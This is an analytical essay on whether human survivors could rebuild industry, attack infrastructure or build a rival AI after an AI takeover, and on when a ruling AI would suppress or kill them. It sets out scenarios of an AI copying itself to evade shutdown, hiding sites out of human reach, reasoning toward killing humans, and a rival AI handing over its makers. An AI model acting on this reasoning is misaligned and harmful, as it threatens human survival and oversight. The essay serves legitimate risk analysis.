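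A doubling time of one to four years thus seems reasonable for the incumbent's first decades of rapid growth, with some chance of much faster growth later. At the slow end of that range, the ratio of the incumbent's industry to a human industry growing at 10% a year would rise less than fivefold in 20 years. The gap would still widen, but so slowly that the starting ratio would matter more than its growth.

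### How fast people could rebuild

Some of the fastest recoveries in history came after the Second World War. West Germany's economy grew by roughly 8% a year in the 1950s, and Japan's by roughly 9 or 10% a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s. So 10% a year is about as fast as any large economy has grown for decades at a time. Output of a single product can grow much faster. Epoch AI calculates that US production of fighter planes grew by a factor of 2.8 a year during the war, as car factories switched to military work. But that growth relied on an industry that already existed, and production collapsed when the war ended.

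West Germany and Japan had lost cities and factories, but they still had tens of millions of people, many of them skilled. They could also buy foreign machines and copy American technology. The mountain community has a hundred thousand people, one damaged dam and nobody to trade with, so its early growth would probably be much slower.

Luisa Rodriguez estimated how long humanity would take to regain present technology after falling back to hunting and gathering. She guessed that an industrial revolution would take about 10,000 years if history ran again. Survivors would inherit books, tools and ruins, so she thought they would recover 3 to 90 times faster, in roughly 100 to 3,700 years. If Britain's industrial revolution was an unusually lucky accident, her range becomes 1,000 to 33,000 years. Rodriguez wrote the draft containing these estimates in 2019 and 2020, and has since warned that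 parts of it are probably substantially wrong. She now thinks lasting stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder.

The community in the mountains starts well ahead of hunter-gatherers, so the low end of Rodriguez's range is more relevant. She draws heavily on Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding technology from scratch, and on conversations with Dartnell and Haydn Belfield. Her examples suggest the first steps could be quick. In the 1980s, a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating generators out of car alternators. Fuel would not be a serious obstacle either, at least for survivors who could reach it. A single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850.

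People can also lose a skill while its products survive. Europeans saw Roman concrete for centuries without being able to make it, and Rodriguez dates its recovery to 1824. Books make such losses less likely now, but only for knowledge that somebody has written down. There are about 2.6 million libraries in the world, some 80,000 of them in countries with very dry regions that would probably escape a nuclear war, and books in dry places can last for centuries.

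Making chips depends on a lot of knowledge that isn't in textbooks. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain fault, and their successors would have to rediscover all of those details.

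The survivors would be worse off than the people in Lee's thought experiment, which leaves billions of people and every machine intact. He raised it as a problem for AIs that wanted to do without human workers. Cotra's replies were about what AI could learn, so they give little reassurance about survivors working from textbooks. But the survivors wouldn't need to match the best plants in Taiwan. Making crude chips like those of the 1970s takes far less unwritten knowledge, though the survivors would need a vast number of them to train even a small AI.

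The rebuilders would also run short of people. A population of 100,000 that grew by 2% a year would take about 570 years to reach eight billion. If its industry grew by 10% a year for a century, output would rise nearly 14,000-fold while the population rose about sevenfold, so output per person would have to rise about 1,900-fold. People could hardly do that without automating nearly everything. Japan's fast growth lasted less than two decades, slowing when the country had caught up with much of the technology it could copy.

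If the survivors did automate everything, Binder's calculation would apply to them, and their industry might also double about every year. But they would first need AI good enough to run the robots. By then they would be close to building a rival AI, which could end the slow contest between the two industries with a sudden jump.

### When a lead compounds

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens when larger economies grow faster because their output buys more labour and research. It illustrates this with the equation

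*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*),

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is an economy's starting size and *k* is a constant. An economy's growth rate is then always *k* times its current size. If the incumbent started ten times as large as the humans, it would also start out growing ten times as fast, and its advantage in both size and speed would keep increasing.

Forethought thinks a country would need more than half of world output to use this against the rest of the world, since otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. It would also have to do without goods that only foreigners make and stop foreigners from copying its technology. Forethought most doubts that it could stop the copying. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting technology developed elsewhere. To prevent this, the American government would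 have to restrain its own companies, which compete to sell abroad, and most of the factories that could build new machines are in other countries anyway.

An incumbent AI would find all this much easier. It would own nearly all the world's industry from the start, and once self-sufficient it would have no need to trade. No competing companies would be trying to sell robots to the mountain villages, unless the incumbent consisted of several AIs that had come into conflict.

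Copying the incumbent's ideas might not help humans much, even if the incumbent took no precautions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* pointed out that spying and leaks happen at a human pace, so a leader's ideas don't spread a hundred times faster just because it advances a hundred times faster.

RAND describes two views of early leads in AI. In one, rivals invest and imitate until the lead wears away, as they have with earlier technologies. In the other, the leader makes its advantage permanent. The first view seems more plausible among countries that trade with one another than between a ruling AI and the people it has defeated. Even trade and freely available technology don't guarantee that followers catch up. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, Britain's income per head was about five times Mali's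 in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. A difference in annual growth of about 0.7 percentage points is enough to do this.

A larger economy can also develop better technology. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that a country with twice its rival's output might have a 30-year technological advantage. This fits the recent past, since economies have doubled about every 30 years while their technology improved. If this relation held after a takeover, a 156,000-fold rise in the output ratio would add about 500 years to the incumbent's technological lead. But that would only be possible if there were another 500 years' worth of technology to invent.

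### What a ceiling would change

Suppose the ruling AI's industry starts ten times as large as the humans' and doubles every year for ten years, then stops growing. If human industry grows 10% a year, it will be about 2.6 times its original size after those ten years, and the AI's will be about 3,950 times as large as the humans'. If nobody interferes with the humans and they keep growing at the same rate, they will need about 87 more years to catch up.

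| Incumbent's industry | Human industry | Ratio after 20 years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year without limit | Grows 10% a year | 1.6 million to 1 | Keeps widening |
| Doubles every year without limit | Doubles every year | 10 to 1 | Holds |
| Doubles ten times in ten years, then stops | Grows 10% a year | 1,500 to 1 | Closes in year 97 |
| Doubles ten times in ten years, then stops | Doubles every 25 years | 5,900 to 1 | Closes in year 333 |
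| Grows 5.8% a year without limit | Grows 10% a year | 4.6 to 1 | Closes in year 59 |

These assumptions are illustrative, and the starting ratio of 10 to 1 is very optimistic for the humans. If the incumbent kept an industry the size of today's world economy and the mountain community produced as much per head as people do now, the ratio would start at about 80,000 to 1. With growth of 10% a year and the same ten-doubling limit, the humans would catch up after about 190 years instead of 97. Starting with a ratio 8,000 times worse adds less than a century because exponential growth closes large gaps quickly if it continues. It probably wouldn't continue without automation, because the community has too few people.

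Ten doublings is a plausible limit for industry confined to the Earth. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight. If an incumbent started with today's energy use and kept today's efficiency, its energy use would equal about a fifth of that sunlight after ten doublings, and all of it after a little over two more. Nuclear power or better efficiency could take it further, but not by many doublings, because the waste heat would make the planet very hot.

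The ruling AI might reach a limit on its size long before or long after it reaches a technological ceiling, the point at which physical law leaves little more to invent. It could cover the Earth with solar panels while its knowledge of physics was still growing, or learn nearly everything worth knowing while most of the solar system was still unused.

Some technologies have physical limits. A good solar panel today turns more than a fifth of the sunlight it receives into electricity, so no future panel can produce even five times as much from the same light. Nothing can carry a message faster than light. Other limits are much further away or unknown. Nobody knows how good the best possible design for a mind is, or how small a self-copying factory can be.

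Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people or their successors will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If that is true, the incumbent and the humans would both reach the same technological ceiling in the end, and the incumbent's lead in knowledge would shrink to nothing. Relations such as the 30-year advantage from twice the output would break down near the ceiling, because even enormous laboratories would have little left to discover.

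The conjecture gives no timescale, and its condition that work not stop would be hard to meet for people living under a hostile ruler. The two sides would also reach the ceiling at very different times. If the incumbent thinks at the speed MIRI uses as a minimum, ten years of its research would equal 100,000 years of work by the same number of equally able people. Slow experiments would reduce that difference, but human researchers have to wait for experiments too. Some discoveries might also require equipment larger than anything the survivors could power. Unless the survivors built an AI to help them, the incumbent could spend most of its existence at the ceiling while they were still working toward it.

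### Equal technology and unequal resources

Even if humans reached the same limits of technology, the ruling AI's industry could remain far larger. Forethought discusses a country that produces 90% of world output because it is ahead in technology. When it reaches the limits of technology, the others catch up and its share falls. But if it uses its temporary lead to take the energy and materials of the solar system, it keeps the larger share permanently, however well the others copy its machines.

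An incumbent that already used all the sunlight that reaches Earth could double its energy use about 30 more times, increasing it about a billion-fold, by collecting the rest of the sun's output. At one doubling a year, it would go from today's world energy use to the sun's whole output in a little over 40 years, and the mountain people might still have only two turbines by then.

Forethought is unsure whether a leading country could take nearly all of these resources, because other countries would anticipate this and might claim a share. Human survivors couldn't claim any without rockets. By the time they had rockets, the AI would have owned these resources for generations and would have machinery around the sun. It might let them have some, but they couldn't count on that.

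Beyond the solar system, the incumbent's growth would slow because nothing can travel faster than light. The space it can reach grows with the cube of time at best. A sphere that has been expanding at the speed of light for 1,000 years takes another 260 years to double its volume, and one that has been expanding for a million years takes another 260,000. In principle, a human economy that still doubled every decade would then be growing far faster than the incumbent's in percentage terms. But it would run out of sunlight and room on Earth long before it noticeably changed the ratio between the two economies.

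The gap can close completely only if the humans have access to as many resources as the incumbent. If both sides stay on Earth and the incumbent leaves half the planet alone, equal technology could bring them roughly level. If the incumbent takes the sun and leaves the humans the Earth, its energy advantage settles at more than a billion to one, even if the humans' descendants have solar panels, computers and factories just as good as the incumbent's.

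## What harm a much weaker humanity could do

Even if the ruling AI had a billion times as much energy as humans, the harm they could do would depend on whether they could reach something vital to it and how much of that it kept in one place. Similarly, a country with twenty nuclear warheads can deter one with thousands, because it only has to be able to destroy a few cities that the other country can't bear to lose.

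Suppose the incumbent can rebuild itself from any one site that survives, and an attack has a 90% chance of destroying each site. With only one site, the attack will probably destroy the incumbent. With ten sites that fail independently, the chance of losing them all is about 35%, and with a hundred it is about 1 in 38,000. Building one site a hundred times as large would give no such protection. But if all the sites ran the same software, a single flaw could disable a hundred of them almost as easily as one.

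A much weaker humanity could therefore hope to attack the AI while it was still concentrated in a few places, or to find a weakness that all its sites shared.

### Attacks on power grids and data centres

An AI that had just taken over would inherit the data centres people had built, and people would know where most of them were. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts that humans who realised what was happening could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers, drastically reducing the number of AIs. But as Vox pointed out in January 2026, today's models already run across several data centres. An AI that expected to be shut down could copy itself to every server it had access to, and stopping it might then require shutting down large parts of the internet.

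In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), the RAND scientist Vermeer considered three methods that the United States might in principle use on its own, at short notice and across the whole world. He assumed that the AI had spread globally and could keep running without human maintainers. The humans in his scenario still have a government, an army and a nuclear arsenal, so they are much better off than the survivors of a takeover would be. If they would struggle to counter such an AI, the mountain community has little chance with the same methods.

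The most violent method is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which creates electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion strongly affects only a small area, so Vermeer estimates that covering even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and large data centres may weaken it more than most buildings do. The pulse would be more likely to disable the power grid, which the AI, hospitals and water pumps all need. Vermeer argues that the attack would make sense only if it did more damage to the AI than to people's ability to keep fighting. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the attack would cripple humans without stopping the AI.

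Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but Vermeer doubts that it would work. The internet has more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, along with satellites and private networks, and he thinks nobody could physically disconnect all of it in time. Attacking the software that directs traffic might be more feasible. But some of that software, such as the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, exists mainly for human convenience, and an AI could use the addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only separate the AI's parts from one another, and people would then have to find and destroy each part without the internet.

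Vermeer's last option is to release "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needed. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other two methods, but calls them highly speculative. He concludes that existing tools, even several used together, probably offer no reliable defence against an AI that has already spread around the world.

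He left out bombing data centres or cutting their power because it would be hard to do everywhere at once, though he thinks such local measures would be better than a pulse when people can identify specific targets. An incumbent might have such targets in its first weeks. Backups would protect its memory and plans but not its factories, and a chip plant takes years to build. If people destroyed enough of the machines that make other machines, they could set the incumbent back by years without deleting any copy of it, but they would lose the use of those machines too.

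### Weapons that hurt people more than machines

Vermeer also led RAND's 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change, and summarised it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team found that launching every warhead in the world would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too spread out. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people. However, the team thought that a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, or that potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to overcome major obstacles to use either.

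A self-sufficient AI would be hard to exterminate for the same reasons people are. It could operate on every continent and replace its losses, and unlike people, it could also keep spare copies of itself.

All three of these threats are also worse for people than for machines. Pathogens don't infect computers. A climate too hot for farming would make data centres harder to cool, but machines don't need food. A nuclear war would destroy both machines and people, but the failed harvests afterward would kill only people. So if humans threatened to cause a global catastrophe, a ruling AI that no longer needed human workers might be better able to survive it than they would.

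As the ruling AI grew, it could put more of itself out of human reach. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs could occupy a small space, perhaps underground, or spread across many headquarters, some of them hidden on computers that people thought were their own. Machinery in orbit or on the Moon would be safe from anyone without rockets, and people can't build and test large rockets without being noticed.

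The mountain community could still damage whatever was nearby. Suppose the incumbent has a million sites on Earth that last 20 years on average, and the villagers wreck ten a year. The incumbent already has to replace 50,000 sites a year because of ordinary wear, so the villagers would add 0.02% to that work. It might not notice that the damage was deliberate. The villagers would do much more harm if one of those ten sites were the only place that made some essential part, but a competent incumbent would have built a second.

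### What the survivors would need for a rival AI

Soares thinks humans would be dangerous mainly because they could build another superintelligence, which might reach targets that humans could not. To build one, they would need chips, electricity, knowledge of how to train an AI and, ideally, an existing model to start from. They might be able to salvage much of this.

An advanced AI chip of the kind sold in 2023 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at best, and perhaps 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> during a long training run. At the lower rate, a thousand of them would do about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. With servers and cooling, the thousand chips would draw about 1.5 megawatts, which a small dam can supply. If the mountain people salvaged a single data-center hall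 of these chips and knew how to use them, they could in principle train an AI as capable as GPT-4 in less than two years.

GPT-4 was no threat to a superintelligence, but the largest training runs have since grown much larger. By 2025, outside estimates put the biggest at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would take the rescued hall about 40 years. Better methods could shorten that. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for five years, the 40-year run would shrink to about 11 weeks. But that progress took thousands of researchers and vast numbers of chips. The survivors would have neither, so they would have to rely on methods written down before the takeover.

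The later the takeover, the better those methods would be. Faster progress, such as Cotra found at Anthropic in the year to October 2026, would also leave better methods behind, provided someone outside the companies had a copy.

The survivors might not need to train a model from scratch. Companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and the best are only some months behind the leading models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte or two, so one ordinary drive can hold it. There are probably copies in universities, offices and bedrooms all over the world. If a copy reached the mountains, the community could start with an AI that had been only a few months behind the one that conquered the world.

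Those months could be very important, though. If the incumbent went from human level to superintelligence in half a year, a model six months behind it would only be at about human level. It could teach the villagers metallurgy, help them mend the turbines, and contribute a lot to chip design. To become a rival, it would still have to make most of the progress to superintelligence, with a thousand chips where the incumbent had millions.

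If running one human-level mind takes 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a rough guess based on comparisons with the brain, the rescued hall could run about 400 such minds. Karnofsky calculated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. His figure is much higher because he assumed a far larger training run than the villagers could manage. Four hundred engineers who never slept would transform life in the valley, but the incumbent might have more minds than that maintaining its solar panels.

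Salvaged hardware and the data on it also decay. Hard disks often fail within about a decade, and flash drives can lose their contents if left unpowered for several years. Chips last longer in a cool, dry place, but power supplies and cooling systems need spare parts. Unless the survivors copied their AI models onto new disks every few years, little might be left by the time their grandchildren had reliable electricity. The incumbent could speed up the loss by collecting chips and erasing models, much as governments already try to track nuclear weapons materials.

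After that, the survivors would have to make their own chips, and the first ones would be little use for AI. A microprocessor of the early 1970s did around 100,000 simple operations a second. Matching one modern AI chip would take at least ten billion of them, and at a watt each they would need as much electricity as ten large nuclear reactors produce. People took about fifty years to get from those microprocessors to modern AI chips, and they had most of the world's economy to draw on.

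The danger from a rival superintelligence would therefore be fairly high just after the takeover, when chips and models were still around. It would fall as they broke down, and rise again only if the survivors' descendants learned to make advanced chips. Until then, the descendants could have a thriving industrial town and still be less able to build a superintelligence than their grandparents were just after the takeover.

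### A rival with goals of its own

One program Vermeer considers is a "hunter/killer AI" that would track down a rogue AI on every computer it had infected and remove it. It would need to be good at breaking into computers, strong enough to beat the rogue and still under human control. Vermeer suspects that it can't be both strong enough and controllable, because the restrictions that kept it obedient would handicap it against an unrestricted opponent.

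He thinks the hunter might compensate by having more computing power, since it could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue would have to scrounge on devices it had hacked. After a takeover, the incumbent would have the data centres and the survivors' AI would have to scrounge, so both its controls and its hardware would handicap it.

The survivors could remove one of those handicaps by giving up on controlling their AI. They might do this out of desperation, or because they did not know how to control one. An AI that took orders from nobody could still break into the incumbent's machines, seize its factories and compete with it for energy. It could even be more dangerous than a loyal one, since the survivors could build it sooner and it would not have to wait for their permission to act.

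A human-level AI built by people would start far behind the ruling superintelligence. To catch up, it would have to design successors much cleverer than itself without being sure that they would share its goals, a problem its makers had also faced. It might hesitate for that reason, and if it stayed at human level, it could do little against a superintelligence beyond sabotage.

A weak rival AI might do better to bargain than to fight. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of defeating the incumbent and taking everything, and will otherwise be deleted. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should accept any secure offer of more than 0.1% of what the incumbent owns. If the fight would destroy 0.5% of the incumbent's property even when the incumbent won, the incumbent would lose about 0.6% on average by fighting. Both sides therefore gain from a settlement anywhere between 0.1% and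 0.6%. The settlement need not benefit humans. Karnofsky warns that the AIs people turn to for help might coordinate with the other AIs, and here the rival could begin by handing over the humans who built it.

Such a deal would be hard to enforce. Once the incumbent knew where the rival's computers were, it could delete the rival and keep the 0.6%. It might also refuse to pay because paying one rival would give later rivals, and the humans who might build them, a reason to try again. The rival could expect payment only if it could already damage the incumbent in response to an attack, for example through copies of itself hidden in the incumbent's machines. A rival with that ability would have more say over the villagers' future than the villagers had ever had.

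### Cheap technology that does vast damage

Humans have so far needed large arsenals or advanced computers to do enormous harm, but they would need neither if some cheap and simple invention could do it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

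Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could hardly have kept the method secret or confiscated all the glass, and sooner or later some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

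Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting, no global authority can solve the problems that states share, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

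Bostrom argues that small groups can pose this sort of danger only if it is extremely easy to do moderate harm or moderately easy to do extreme harm. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could make a disease that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

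Only some of these inventions would endanger a ruling AI. The disease would not harm it. Easily made nuclear bombs would destroy machines as well as people, but each would destroy only one site, and an AI with a million sites could survive losing hundreds. Bostrom expects that only a tiny minority of people would want to destroy civilisation at great cost to themselves, but far more villagers might be willing to bomb the machines that had killed their families. If one in a thousand of them had the will and the means, the AI would face a hundred bombers. They would be a serious nuisance on Earth but would not affect its property elsewhere.

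Bostrom also discusses accidents. In 1954, American scientists expected a test bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one of its ingredients. He imagines a physics experiment with a similar hidden error that converts the whole Earth into an exotic form of matter. An incumbent with copies on other planets would survive that. It might not survive another accident he describes, in which an experiment makes the vacuum of space collapse into a different state, because the collapse would spread at close to the speed of light. Physicists think the chance of this is negligible. If they are wrong, the incumbent's own experiments would be as dangerous to it as those of a human village with a particle accelerator.

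For machines, the nearest equivalent of a deadly pathogen would be a self-copying program that exploited a flaw they all shared. Vermeer's digital vermin are a crude version. If a few clever people could write such a program on an old laptop, the incumbent could be in danger however large its industry was. But it would know its own software far better than they did, so they would have to find a flaw it had missed. It could also vary its designs or keep some machines disconnected.

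An incumbent would have good defences against most of the technologies Bostrom calls black balls, because a world it governed closely would no longer be semi-anarchic. The world would have a single authority and perhaps guards like those Shulman proposes, although the survivors' motives would still vary. The incumbent would probably have discovered most of the dangerous technologies itself, and so would know what to look for long before the survivors found them. Bostrom adds that a vulnerability can close when someone invents a protection against it, so a weapon that could have ruined the incumbent in its first year might not harm it a century later.

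In the cases we know of, destructive inventions have usually helped the stronger side harm the weaker one. Bostrom says that no civilisation seems to have been destroyed by its own inventions, but several have been destroyed by other people's. Ocean-going ships and the weapons they carried were a "black ball", his term for a civilisation-destroying technology, for many of the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

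### Wars between unequal sides

Still, weak sides have won wars surprisingly often. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least ten times as strong as the other, with strength measured as population multiplied by the size of the armed forces. The weak side won nearly 30% of them. Arreguín-Toft (2007), in *How a superpower can end up losing to the little guys*, extended the period to 2003 and got almost the same figure. In the last of four fifty-year periods, the weak side won more than half of the wars.

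These figures overstate the success of the weak. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, and his measure leaves out technology. In most of the famous cases, the strong side lost by withdrawing. North Vietnam outlasted the United States without ever threatening to occupy it. A similar result might satisfy survivors of a takeover who only wanted the incumbent to leave their valley, but it would not unseat the incumbent.

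The political scientist Andrew Mack explained such results by what each side had at stake. A weak country may be fighting for its existence, while a strong one usually isn't, so its public or ruling elite eventually tires of the war. Arreguín-Toft thinks this is incomplete, because strong countries often convince themselves that a distant war is vital. He puts more weight on strategy. The strong side won 76% of the time when the two sides used similar approaches, either army against army or guerrillas against an enemy that attacked civilians. When they used opposite approaches, such as guerrillas against a conventional army, the weak side won 63% of the time. Those wars also lasted nearly five years on average, compared with under three for the others, which gave the strong side more time to tire of fighting.

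An incumbent AI has no voters who might tire of a war, and probably no rival politicians, so it could wait a thousand years for the guerrillas to give up. A long war might help the survivors only if the incumbent had a better use for its machines and decided that the mountains weren't worth the effort.

Guerrillas also depend on their enemy's restraint. They need somewhere to hide and people to feed them, and they leave their farms and families within the enemy's reach while they are away fighting. Arreguín-Toft points out that they suffer ruinous losses if the enemy doesn't hold back, or if it aims to destroy the people themselves. On his measure, the United States and its allies were about 53 times as strong as North Vietnam. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, concluded in 1967 that reaching North Vietnam's breaking point would have meant something close to genocide. North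 Vietnam could win partly because the United States would not go that far. An AI indifferent to human deaths would consider only how many machines the job required.

The technology gap might matter even more than restraint. In January 1879, at Isandlwana in southern Africa, about 20,000 Zulu warriors, most of them carrying spears and shields, overran a British camp defended by roughly 1,800 men with modern rifles and artillery. They killed more than 1,300 of the defenders. This was about as effective a blow as a technologically weaker army has ever struck, but Britain still had nearly all its soldiers and factories. It sent reinforcements and had broken the Zulu army by July. The Zulus had also outnumbered the camp by more than ten to one, and the survivors of a takeover could not count on having any numerical advantage.

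Mountains protected one weaker people for a long time. From 1830, the Murids of the Caucasus raided Russian forts and then vanished into thick beech forest, where the Russian army could neither catch them nor bring up its heavy guns. The Russians eventually cut down so much of the forest that Chechnya was nearly bare. By 1859 they could get artillery within range of the mountain strongholds, and the resistance soon collapsed. Arreguín-Toft also lists this among the few wars in which conciliation, such as bribes or offers of amnesty, affected the outcome, so artillery may not fully explain the defeat. Removing the Murids' cover with axes took the Russians nearly thirty years, but an incumbent with enough robots could clear the forests around the mountain community in a season. It would also have no particular reason to offer an amnesty first.

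## Whether a small threat would still justify suppression

A well-established ruling AI would have little to fear from guerrillas in the mountains, but it might still get rid of them. People swat harmless flies because swatting takes almost no effort. Even if rebuilding human industry posed only a slight danger, an AI that counts only its own losses may stop it if it expects to lose less by doing so than by letting it continue.

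### Comparing two very small numbers

Suppose the incumbent keeps guards over the survivors. Let *r* be the remaining chance that they do it serious harm, *L* the share of its resources it would then lose, and *g* the share it spends on guarding them. Let *c* be the share it would spend on killing them all, and *v* the value it places on having them alive, whether it likes them or finds them useful. Killing them is better for the incumbent than guarding them only if

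*rL* + *g* > *c* + *v*.

Killing would also have to be better than doing nothing, which saves *g* but leaves a larger risk.

In his reply under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guesses that *g* is below a trillionth and *r* is below a billionth once the early window has closed. Even if serious harm meant losing everything, so that *L* is 1, the left side would be about a billionth at most. He also guesses that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans. Adding that to the left side brings the total in favor of killing them to about two billionths at most.

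The right side may be even smaller, though. If the incumbent used all the energy the solar system could supply, a billionth of that would be as much as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and killing a hundred thousand villagers would take far less. Killing them might also take less energy than guarding them. Three guards per villager at 20 watts each would use 6 megawatts. An extermination campaign that used 100 megawatts for a year would use as much energy as about 17 years of guarding, and the guards would have to stay as long as there were villagers. So if *v* is exactly zero, posing only a tiny threat doesn't protect the villagers.

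If *v* is more than about two billionths, however, killing isn't worthwhile, whatever the value of *c*. This is why Christiano thinks the argument should be about whether an AI would care about humans even slightly, and why he complained that Soares had skipped that question. Human societies spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A faint wish to see humans dead would be just as decisive in favor of killing them.

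The AI could have a reason to spare humans without being fond of them. Carl Shulman mentions trade, science and uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond. Christiano adds that humans who had kept control of their own AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might spare its humans. Soares doesn't find this reasoning plausible, but it would only need to be worth a couple of billionths to the AI to justify sparing them.

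Ryan Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks it perhaps 85% likely that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and 30% likely that the motive would be strong enough for it to use more than a thousandth of its resources. One reader put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15%, mostly because of the prospect of trade with aliens.

The same reader gave an example that makes a small preference look less reliable than Christiano suggests. In it, an AI loses one point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses for itself. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it would slow its expansion a little to avoid killing them. But if it could reach 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> stars, as Bostrom estimates, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all would be as bad as losing six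 billion stars for certain, and it would kill everyone to remove that risk. The mountain community would be in even more danger, since its hundred thousand people are worth only a hundred stars to this AI. A small preference protects people reliably only if it grows with the AI's wealth, like a tithe, because a fixed amount per person can be too small even when it is generous by human standards.

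A small preference for keeping people alive would protect them even less in the early window, when the AI's hold on power is weak. If killing people raised its chance of staying in power by one percentage point, that would be worth a hundredth of everything it hoped to own, which is ten million times as much as a preference worth a billionth of the total. Greenblatt agrees that very small motives probably wouldn't prevent such deaths.

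An AI that wanted humans alive might still not leave them able to rebuild their industry. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people only as uploads, which are digital copies of their minds, might take about a trillionth of an AI's resources. Keeping their bodies alive in a shelter would take more, and preserving the Earth would take the most, though probably still under a billionth. An AI with a very weak preference for keeping humans alive might choose uploads because they take the fewest resources. People would then survive in some sense, but they would have no physical industry to rebuild.

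### Attacking before the enemy grows

Research on preventive war gives a more careful account of when a strong side should attack a weaker one. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, describes two states that repeatedly divide something valuable. War would destroy part of it, so both states would always prefer some peaceful division to war. But, as Mohseni also argues, the rising state can't credibly promise to stay moderate. The declining state attacks if it expects to lose more by declining than by fighting now.

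Fearon points out that a declining state may attack because it fears having to accept a worse peace later, even if it doesn't expect anyone to attack it. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised not to, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. After a takeover, the mountain people might have no wish to destroy the ruling AI. But the AI could still have a reason to attack them first if they might grow strong enough to claim half the Earth or a share of the sun's energy.

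Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple threshold for very patient states. Suppose war would destroy a fraction *d* of what the two sides are fighting over, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. The declining side prefers to fight now if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war would destroy a fifth of everything, it is worth fighting only to prevent an increase of more than 25 percentage points. But if war against the villagers would destroy only a billionth of what the incumbent owns, preventing an increase of slightly more than one in a billion is enough to justify it. A much stronger incumbent has less to fear but also loses less by fighting, so we can't tell from its strength alone whether it would attack.

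Simon Goldstein, a philosopher who applies the same theory in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), limits it to AIs of roughly human-level power for this reason. He thinks such models don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the losses from conflict also shrink as one side becomes vastly stronger. That seems right about the bargaining, since the villagers have little to offer or withhold. But the point about timing still holds. An incumbent has no preventive motive if the humans' chance of winning is falling, because it would rather fight next year than this year, and by then it may not need to fight at all. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who found the preventive motive much weaker when the challenger is unlikely to overtake the leader.

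The humans' chances usually fall as the ruling AI's industrial lead grows. A hidden rival AI is an exception, because its makers don't have to catch up with the incumbent themselves. Their chance of winning might stay near zero for a century, then jump within six months.

Sudden jumps matter because they leave no time for bargaining. Powell describes two states dividing territory, where each concession strengthens the side that receives it. If each concession changes the military balance only slightly, the weakening side can keep conceding without a war. But if the next piece of land contains a mountain pass that would transform the other side's prospects, the weakening side may fight to keep it. A steelworks that grew by 10% a year would give the incumbent many chances to demand that the villagers stop. An AI that improved itself in secret might give the incumbent only one chance, which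 it might miss.

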